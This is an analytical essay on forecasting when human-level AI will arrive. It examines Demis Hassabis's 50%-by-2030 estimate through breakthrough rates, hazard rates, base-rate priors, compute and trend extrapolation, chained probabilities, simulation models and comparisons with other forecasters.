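If big advances in AI have arrived at a fairly steady rate, that rate can be used to estimate roughly when the next one will come, even if nobody can describe it yet. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Critics object that Hassabis cannot date an advance he cannot describe, especially as his list of missing abilities may be incomplete, but this objection goes too far.

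The table uses three well-known cases. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the original model. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel credits Christiano with inventing this method while he worked at OpenAI.

| Advance | First shown | Landmark use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | About three years |
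| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | About five years |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Standard at leading companies, 2025 | About one year |

Three advances came in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, or about one every three years and four months. At that rate, counting from the interview in April 2026, one more advance would arrive on average in August 2029, and a second around the end of 2032. So 2030 is a reasonable guess if one idea is missing, but optimistic if two are.

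The rate of breakthroughs depends heavily on what counts as one. If only advances on the level of AlphaGo and the Transformer count, as in Hassabis's December remark, the list might contain only those two, from 2016 and 2017. Hassabis told Tan that today's reasoning models partly revive ideas from AlphaGo. Counting smaller advances would give a much higher rate, but they might not be enough.

An advance that solves a particular problem is also less likely than an advance of some kind. Patel notes that researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. Both turned out to be useful for much else, but neither gave models continual learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, once guessed that the chance of a breakthrough, such as learning during use, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year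 or two was about 8% a year, or about one in 12 years. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes the guess. Kokotajlo has since moved to a much earlier date and expects superintelligence in 2027.

The delays in the table also make human-level AI by 2030 less likely, because an idea first published in 2029 might not be part of a working system in time. But the missing idea may already have been published. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, argues that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because its main component, attention, was already known. If he is right, AI systems that keep trying combinations of known ideas might find the next design sooner than people would. His claim is easier to believe in hindsight, though, because researchers in 2015 also knew many other ideas that led nowhere.

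The past rate may not continue, either. According to Noahpinion, the economists Imas and Garicano conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but automated research could speed up the search. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to adjust the rate for it.

### Barriers that fell

People who expect AGI soon can also argue that larger models and better engineering have removed supposed barriers before, including in mathematics. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson thought it would be just another benchmark. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, and in July 2026 Patel admitted in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson had been right.

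Patel had also asked Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields did not make discoveries by connecting ideas across them. He now attributes the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 to this kind of connection.

Both cases show that barriers can fall quickly once someone has found the right method. They don't show that scale is enough by itself, because both depended on reasoning models, one of the advances in the table. Software may be a better example of what engineering can do. On 14 January, a METR researcher published forecasts for 2026. A month later, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. In April, Patel did not know what had made long-running coding agents work, and wondered whether companies had merely added more practice environments.

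Learning on the job remains a barrier. Patel described it in June 2025, and 17 months later, despite larger models and better agents, he still had no AI video editor. AI systems overcame barriers in mathematics and coding on tasks where a program can score an attempt, but an employer may need weeks to judge whether a new worker is improving. Patel has suggested that customers could try an AI system for a month and then send its developer a report card. Thousands of customers could do this at once, but if the developer retrained the model on each month's reports before the next trial began, it would get only 48 rounds between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030.

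## How a probability by 2030 is built and what it means

Hassabis gave his 50% without showing a calculation. Other forecasters publish theirs, and their methods can produce very different probabilities from the same facts. The results are also easy to misread.

A full timeline is a probability distribution over possible dates for AGI. "50% by the end of 2030" gives only the median of that distribution. It doesn't specify how likely AGI is by 2028, or whether the remaining 50% falls mostly in the early 2030s or is spread out to the end of the century.

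### Two forecasts with the same median

The table shows two invented forecasts made in January 2026. (Both are lognormal curves, with spreads of 0.3 and 1.2 on the logarithmic scale.)

| AGI by the end of | Tight forecast | Forecast with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 2028 | 4% | 34% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| 2032 | 87% | 61% |
| 2035 | 99% | 72% |
| 2050 | almost 100% | 91% |

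A student who starts a five-year PhD in January 2026 has an even chance of finishing before AGI under either forecast. The two forecasts differ widely for shorter and longer plans. A government that believes the tight forecast can safely spend two years drafting rules, and has little reason to fund research that won't produce results until after 2035. Under the long-tailed forecast, the rules have a 22% chance of coming too late, and a ten-year research programme has a 28% chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

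The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that almost everyone should hold a forecast of the second kind, because well-informed people still disagree so widely. He uses the example of Kokotajlo, whom people often cite for very early dates. In Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord describes it, the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Such curves have a long tail toward later dates because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can always arrive later.

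Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's own median date for transformative AI is 2038. He thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but he defends slow projects such as writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees roughly a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Under Hassabis's 50%, it would keep only half, still enough to justify an exceptionally good book.

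### How the number should change with time

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate h is the same every year, a 50% chance over the five years from January 2026 means that

(1 − h)^5 = 0.5

so h is about 13%. If 2026 passes without AGI and nothing else changes, four years remain, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls to 1 − 0.87^4, or about 43%.

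The drop depends on the shape of the distribution. The next table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 for a forecaster whose only relevant evidence is that AGI has not arrived yet.

| At the start of | Constant hazard of 13% | Tight forecast | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2027 | 43% | 50% | 45% |
| 2028 | 34% | 50% | 36% |
| 2029 | 24% | 48% | 25% |
| 2030 | 13% | 35% | 13% |

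Someone with the tight forecast, which gives almost no chance of AGI before 2029, can repeat "50% by 2030" for three years without contradiction. Someone who gave the earlier years a larger chance needs new evidence to stay at 50%, because each year that passes without AGI otherwise lowers the probability.

With a constant hazard, the median stays five years away until AGI arrives. A receding date, a common complaint about AI forecasts, is therefore reasonable when the event has a steady chance of happening and has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in past predictions, in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when someone asks them, though the data behind this finding are limited. Forecasters would be wrong to let the median recede without also lowering the probability for a fixed year.

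A consistent forecaster also can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction. Suppose he starts 2026 at 50% and assumes a constant hazard. There is a 13% chance that AGI arrives that year, which takes his probability to 100%, and an 87% chance that it doesn't, which lowers his probability to 43%. The average is the 50% he started with. If he expected new evidence to raise the figure on average, he should raise it now. Hassabis said in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer". That is reasonable as a description of his past revisions, but if he expects to keep moving his date earlier, he hasn't yet moved it far enough.

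### Do Hassabis's dates fit together?

In January 2026, Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance by 2030, but he also gave a range of five to 10 years, which starts as 2030 ends.

Most people would take the middle of a range as the speaker's central estimate. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 under that reading of four statements Hassabis made in 2026, first assuming a constant hazard and then a distribution as narrow as the tight forecast above. The percentages are illustrations and do not come from Hassabis.

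| Statement | Assumed median | By end of 2030, constant hazard | By end of 2030, tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: five to 10 years | 7.5 years | 37% | 9% |
| February: five to eight years | 6.5 years | 41% | 17% |
| End of May: 2030, plus or minus a year | mid-2030 | 54% | 65% |
| October: two to three years | 2.5 years | 69% | 96% |

On this reading, the January range does not fit a 50% chance by 2030, and the mismatch is severe if Hassabis had a narrow distribution in mind. The range does fit if "five" was the date with even odds and "10" was a later date by which he was fairly confident. With a constant hazard, the chance would be 50% after five years and 75% after ten. That is an unusual way to use a range, but people speaking on a stage seldom choose ranges with percentiles in mind. In the Stanford remark that Marcus quotes, Hassabis said "maybe like 2030", which is too loose to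 treat as an exact forecast.

The change by October is too large for loose wording to explain. With a constant hazard and no new evidence, a 50% chance in January would have fallen to about 44% by late October. For it to rise to 69% instead, the evidence from those months would have to be nearly three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it is not. The acceleration in AI research might be evidence that strong. The change in tone may also have another cause. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A date he chooses partly for its effect is a less reliable guide to his probability, though his acknowledgement doesn't show that he misreported his beliefs.

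### Asking people

The simplest way to get a probability is to define the event, ask experts for dates or probabilities, and combine their answers. Experts can consider things that no formula includes, such as how a research programme feels to the people working on it.

Combining the answers can hide what the experts believe. If half of a panel says 80% and the other half says 20%, the average is 50%, a figure that nobody on the panel holds. Splits of this size do occur. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. (In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, though full validation could take years.)

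The method's main weakness is that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. It has never happened, so nobody can check which experts are good at forecasting it, whereas weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right.

Crowd forecasting websites such as Metaculus partly get round this by using people with good records on other questions. Their forecasts also reflect news much sooner than annual surveys do. But a website has to define AGI so that a moderator can later decide whether it has arrived, and this usually makes the target narrower and easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on such sites too early for anyone using a broader definition, such as Hassabis's, which is among the broadest.

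### Counting the years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) looked for a base rate for AGI, meaning a starting probability that ignores the details of current systems. He imagined a person who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort researchers had put in and that they had not yet built AGI.

The simplest version of the method has four steps:

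1. Treat each year as a trial that could have produced AGI but failed.
2. Choose a chance of success for the first year, written as 1/X.
3. Lower the chance after each failure. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(X + n).
4. Combine the yearly chances up to the date of interest.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that each year can be treated as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a biased coin, in which AGI is either developed or not. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of AGI in 2021 is therefore 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

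Davidson rejects this version because setting X at 2 means AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of the field. He looked at comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and settled on an X between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300, the chance by 2036 falls to 4%. He also measured trials by growth in research labour or computing power instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so each year contained many trials, which raised the estimates two- to fourfold. His overall figure was 8% by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave figures from 1% to 18%.

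For a forecast made in January 2026, after 69 failures, the same formula with X at 300 gives a 1.3% chance for the next five years. Even Laplace's rule gives 7%. Such base rates alone can't produce a 50% chance by 2030, so almost all of Hassabis's figure must come from what he knows about current systems.

Davidson meant his result as a starting point, to be updated with that kind of evidence. To get from 8% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by the date as if it does not. The progress of language models since 2021 might well be evidence that strong, but the method cannot measure its strength.

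The choice of X is the main weakness, because it affects the result more than any other input and Davidson calls the reference classes behind it highly subjective. Even so, the decades without AGI are only weak evidence against its arrival soon, and a forecaster who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have assumed from the start that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

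### Matching the brain's computing power

In a compute-based model, the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, usually by comparison with the human brain, and then projects when a company will be able to afford that much. Because each input is uncertain, the result is a probability distribution over dates. Legg's prediction, which Hassabis recalled as 20 years from 2010, was an early and much simpler forecast of this kind. Legg has said he based it on continued exponential growth in computing power.

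Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is the best-known full model. It compared the training of an AI system with several quantities from biology, because nobody knew which comparison was right. It also counted improvements in algorithms as extra computing, in a measure called effective compute. Its median forecast was around 2050, according to Sarma and colleagues. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than the report had assumed, and analyses with newer data put the central date for models of this type around 2030.

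Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many powers of ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave an 80% chance that the computation needed to run AGI is within four powers of ten of the brain's, in either direction, a range that spans a factor of 100 million. If the compute needed for training were equally uncertain, available compute would take about 11 years to cross that range if it grew fivefold a year, and about 45 years if it grew by 50% a year. Uncertainty about the brain therefore makes the forecast date only somewhat less certain while companies are expanding compute quickly, but much less certain once they slow down.

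A deeper objection is that matching the brain's computing power may not be enough for human-level AI. A company could have ample compute and still not know how to train a system that learns on the job. Forecasters can't use the comparison with biology to estimate how long it will take to find the right algorithm.

### Extending a trend

In trend extrapolation, the forecaster picks a measure of capability, works out how fast it has been growing, chooses a level that would count as success, and calculates when the trend will reach that level. This method requires no comparison with the brain.

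As a simple example, METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. Recent measurements suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months, while from 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months on average. Seven doublings take 28 months at the faster rate and 49 months at the slower one.

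| Target | Doublings | One doubling every four months | One doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month, 50% success | 3.4 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| One work year, 50% success | 7 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| Ten work years, 50% success | 10.3 | summer 2029 | early 2032 |
| One work year, 80% success | 9.4 | spring 2029 | autumn 2031 |

(The last row starts from Naam's figure of three hours for the same model.)

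The forecast date depends as much on the target horizon as on how fast horizons grow. Nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to AGI, and a tenfold error in the target horizon moves the date by 13 to 23 months. Horizons also depend on the tasks used to measure them, which here are software tasks that a program can score.

To turn the dates into a probability, the forecaster has to estimate how likely each growth rate is. The horizon reaches a work year by the end of 2030 if the average doubling time stays below about eight months. A forecaster who gives that an 80% chance, and thinks a system with such a horizon has a 60% chance of being AGI, multiplies the two to get 48%. Two people could agree on the trend and still disagree widely on AGI, because they differ on how likely such a system is to be AGI.

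Forecasters often don't know which part of the past to extend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or fall back to the older average. He often forecast about halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster path. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks much smaller on an ordinary chart.

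Extrapolation cannot predict a break in a trend, whether from a new method or from a shortage of chips. Sarma and colleagues add the risk of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. If companies train models to do well on a benchmark, scores can keep rising on trend while the broader ability the benchmark is meant to measure improves more slowly.

### Multiplying the conditions

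Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten probabilities together.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
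| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays prompted by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

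The method makes a forecaster's reasoning easy to inspect, and anyone who disagrees with one number can replace it. But a long chain of conditions easily produces a small probability. Ten conditions at 80% each give 11%. For the result to reach 50%, the ten conditions must average 93%.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that this approach gives "systematically low answers". One reason is that the chain may leave out other routes to the same result. AI systems that are brilliant at research but slow at learning physical skills, for example, might solve the second problem themselves. Great success on one condition can also make up for failure on another, since very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for chips. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier conditions have come true. In a world that already has AGI algorithms, investors would probably pay for far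 more chip factories than they do today.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this charge. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they kept the conditions general enough to cover different routes. They also say their numbers are properly conditional. For instance, they assume much faster construction of chip factories in a world close to AGI, but also a higher risk of war and strict regulation.

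Their defence is reasonable, but it does not remove the problem that one condition can make up for another. Their estimate for running costs partly allows for this, because it combines the software's needs with hardware progress. Even so, that 16% estimate lowers the result more than any other condition, and it rests largely on the comparison with the brain.

Their target is also far more demanding than Hassabis's definition of AGI in cost and the number of systems, since he would count a single expensive system that existed only in a laboratory. The first two conditions, which concern the software, multiply to 24%, or 60 times the final figure.

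A chain can also help test Hassabis's forecast. In April he listed four abilities that AI still lacks. A 50% chance of having all four by 2030 requires about an 84% chance for each if progress on them is independent, but only a 50% chance of a single discovery if that discovery would supply all four. His forecast is therefore much easier to defend if the gaps share a cause. He seems to think at least some of them do, since he compares memory in AI with memory in the brain.

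### Simulating the whole process

Simulation models let AI affect its own rate of progress, whereas the methods above take that rate as given. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published a prominent simulation model in December 2025. Its three stages are automating coding, automating research taste and an intelligence explosion (narrated version, LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2025).

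In outline, a model of this kind works as follows:

1. The researchers write equations for how labour, compute and existing AI systems produce better AI.
2. They choose a range of plausible values for each unknown number in the equations.
3. A computer picks one value from each range and calculates a possible future.
4. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of futures in which a milestone arrives by 2030 is the probability.

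The result depends heavily on how researchers set up the equations. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's sensitivity to a single number, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has fewer parts and does not separate research taste from software engineering. This simplicity avoids some of the sensitivity, but it also prevents the model from describing what happens after AI surpasses human researchers.

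In November 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its model with METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from those findings that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A laboratory reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the median date moved later.

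Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from evidence, but it works best when the evidence is precise and the model is roughly right. Here the evidence is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 from all causes. The model also gave less than a 4% chance to what seems to have happened, so its equations may be wrong, and the few futures that fit may fit for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no strong conclusions. They also ran several simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but many of the extrapolations use the same recent data from Anthropic.

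### A way to arrive at 50%

Hassabis's remarks to Tan in April suggest a much simpler calculation. He thought it was about 50-50 whether AGI needs one or two big new ideas. The other two numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if existing techniques are enough, and a 25% chance if they are not. The overall chance is then

0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%

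The 25% is at least plausible. If breakthroughs continue at their 2017 to 2026 rate of one every three years and four months, there is a 39% chance of at least one between April 2026 and the end of 2027. That would leave three years to turn it into a working system. If only half of all breakthroughs supply what AGI is missing, the chance drops to 22%.

| Change to the inputs | More optimistic | More pessimistic |
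|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI needs a big idea: 30% or 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance by 2030 without that need: 90% or 60% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Chance by 2030 with that need: 40% or 10% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| All three changes together | 75% | 25% |

None of these changes would look unreasonable to someone who follows the field, but together they can move a 50% forecast to 25% or 75%. A 50% forecast therefore doesn't rule out much, and two people who forecast 40% and 60% may disagree only about one input that neither can measure.

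In this calculation, if 2030 ends without AGI, the chance that AGI needs a big new idea rises from 50% to 75%. The forecaster should then expect a longer wait than before, because it is now less likely that existing ideas are enough.

### Soon or much later

Growth in computing power could produce a similar pattern. According to Sarma and colleagues, the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so each year's models have tested what a large increase in compute can do. If that growth slows around 2030, each year's models will test a smaller increase.

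Growth in AI computing power probably has to slow at some point. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient in 15 years, or 36% better a year. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. To sustain that with hardware improving 36% a year, spending on chips would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology companies' investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year, based on plans for 2025. Four years of 2.4-fold growth would take it to about $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of the world's current economic output. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build. A company can make its largest training run grow faster than the total stock by giving it a larger share of the company's chips, but only until the run uses all of them.

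As a hypothetical example, suppose AGI needs between one and ten million times as much training compute as the largest run at the start of 2026, and the requirement is equally likely to fall in each of the seven tenfold steps in that range. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises about 3,100-fold by the end of 2030. That covers three and a half of the seven steps, so the chance of AGI by then is 50%. If growth then falls to 43% a year, with 36% from better hardware and the rest from slightly larger budgets, covering the other three and a half steps takes more than 22 years.

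In this example, each year up to 2030 adds ten percentage points to the chance of AGI, and each year after that only about two. If AGI had not arrived by 2031, a forecaster would have to move the median to about 2042, compared with the end of 2035 under a constant hazard. In this sense, AGI may come either soon or much later, so people who expect it by 2030 have good reason to plan for the 2040s as well.

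The main objection is that compute is only one source of progress. If AI systems take over much of AI research, better algorithms could make up for slower growth in hardware. Large profits from AI could also fund more chips than today's economy can afford. But automated research needs compute for its experiments, so a shortage of chips might slow progress in algorithms as well as hardware. So far there is little sign of the slowdown. Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, more computing when models are used, and better software around agents. In October 2026 he found that all four were still working.

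### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Governments or companies could also slow progress on purpose. Lifland and colleagues state that their dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast is therefore conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of an event assuming something else holds. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of such a slowdown.

Suppose a deliberate slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, and AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, which is 50%. Someone who says 60% assuming no slowdown and someone who says 50% overall may therefore have the same underlying estimates. If the chance of a slowdown rises to 50%, the overall figure falls to 40%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

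Hassabis does not seem to have attached a condition to his 50%. If he meant it unconditionally, his estimate of the chance that human-level AI is technically possible by 2030 must be higher than 50%, because regulation, war or an economic crisis could prevent it in some of the futures he was considering. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risk of such events separately. Their probabilities of avoiding each of five derailments multiply to 38%, which leaves about a 62% chance that at least one would prevent their version of AGI by 2043 even if the technical work succeeded.

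Conditional forecasts are more useful than a single probability to people who can influence the outcome. A minister who hears that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 doesn't learn whether export controls or a treaty would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a timeline would differ under particular policies or levels of investment. These forecasts are harder to score because only the one for the policy actually adopted can be checked.

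A forecast can also change what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published theirs with a call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies paused and AGI did not arrive in the next few years, the dates would look wrong to anyone who had forgotten that they assumed no pause, even if they had been right about what would have happened without one.

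## Comparison with faster and slower forecasts

At the end of 2026, forecasts of human-level AI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. Part of that spread comes from real disagreement about AI. The rest exists because forecasters predicted different events, made different assumptions about regulation, or gave their dates before important news came out.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave one of the earliest dates in a November interview with Patel. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to work at Epoch AI, gave Patel one of the later ones the same month. Legg's forecast and the blogger Scott Alexander's fall between them. Legg was still "comfortable" with his in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Alexander, who helped write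 *AI 2027*, gives his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

Two of the forecasts come from groups. Metaculus had roughly 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each of its two main AGI questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting political events).

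| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence: AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year | Development does not slow | Patel |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
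| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | The same | Lifland and colleagues |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than people at everything | One to two years, "maybe a little longer" | None stated | World Economic Forum |
| Legg, September 2026 | "Minimal" AGI: the cognitive tasks most people do | 50% by 2028 | None stated | CNA |
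| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 | None | Metaculus |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive capabilities | Two to three years | None stated | Tom's Guide |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | The same | 50% by 2030 | None stated | Kahn |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | None | Metaculus |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated | Astral Codex Ten |
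| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated | Patel |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Marcus, mid-2026 | Hassabis's definition of AGI | Not this decade | None stated | Marcus |
| LeCun, January 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Never from language models alone; no date | None stated | Kahn |

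Some of these entries are easy to misread. The AI Futures Project's "likely" can mean little more than even odds, since Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research in 2027 was "slightly more likely than not". Alexander's median of 2034 is compatible with his having helped write *AI 2027*. In a note added later to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

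### How to compare two forecasts

A fair comparison takes four steps, in this order:

1. Match the event. Check what each forecaster's system must be able to do, and whether both dates are medians.
2. Match the conditions, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown.
3. Match the date of the evidence, since a forecast from January cannot reflect what happened in the autumn.
4. Treat only the gap that remains as disagreement, and look for the premise behind it.

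Kokotajlo and Erdil are a useful first comparison because they spoke to each other. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The 13-year gap is a poor measure of their disagreement, because automating AI research is a much smaller job than automating everything. Patel instead compares their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts this at more than 50% and Erdil at about 20%.

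Kokotajlo assumes that companies do not slow down substantially, while Erdil stated no such condition. If Erdil saw a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule the event out, his 20% would rise to about 27% (20% divided by 0.75) without one, narrowing the gap by about 7 points. They had the same evidence, so the remaining gap of about 25 points comes from interpreting it differently.

Erdil said the main difference was how much each of them believed in a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips until they achieve something like ten years of progress in six months. He does not think the evidence is strong enough to make that probable. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the compute available for experiments would limit this self-improvement.

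### Hassabis and Amodei

At Davos, Amodei's forecast of one to two years had its midpoint in mid-2027. Hassabis's median was the end of 2030, about three and a half years later.

Some of the difference between the forecasts comes from how they define human-level AI. Kahn reports that Amodei expected "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years. Hassabis's definition required the highest human ability in every field, and also a body. A gap of this kind might take several years to cross. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His full AGI covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, which is very close to Hassabis's target.

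Amodei's system would be better than minimal AGI but might fall short of full AGI. If it lies halfway between them, Hassabis should expect it one and a half to three years before his own target, between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The gap between their forecasts then shrinks to between six months and two years. But halfway is a guess, and Amodei also spoke on stage of AI better than people at "everything", which leaves little to adjust for except having a body. After this adjustment, the gap could be anything from six months to almost the full three and a half years.

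The other two steps change nothing. Neither man attached a condition, and they spoke on the same day with access to similar evidence. (Amodei also gave no probability, so his date may be a most likely year and not a median. With a long tail, his median would be later and the gap smaller still.)

The remaining gap between the forecasts comes from the question Amodei raised at Davos, whether AI can close the self-improvement loop through coding alone. Hassabis's doubts about missing ideas matter less, since automated researchers might find those ideas.

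Comparing Hassabis's October forecast directly with Amodei's from January would be a mistake, because Hassabis had nine more months of evidence and the midpoints are only about 21 months apart. The same words can also refer to different years, depending on when they were said. The Free Press Journal notes that Amodei, too, once said two to three years, but he said it in January 2025 and so meant 2027 or early 2028.

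### Hassabis and the LEAP experts

Between Hassabis's 2030 and the LEAP experts' 2050 there are 20 years, and matching the two forecasts makes the gap wider in most respects.

LEAP's standard is lower than Hassabis's. A system could outperform 90% of physicists without producing a theory like general relativity, so the panel would presumably give an even later date for Hassabis's target. However, the panel is forecasting when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it is built. Even if agreement took five years, the experts' median for the system itself would be around 2045.

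The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. The chance of such agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 50%), though medians from two separate questions don't multiply exactly. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of reaching a harder target by 2030.

The LEAP experts answered in April and May 2026, with more evidence than Hassabis had at Davos but less than he had in October, when he said two to three years. But when Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made a large revision in November, after METR's report, his forecast moved by about three years. A shift of that size would still leave the LEAP experts' forecast in the late 2040s.

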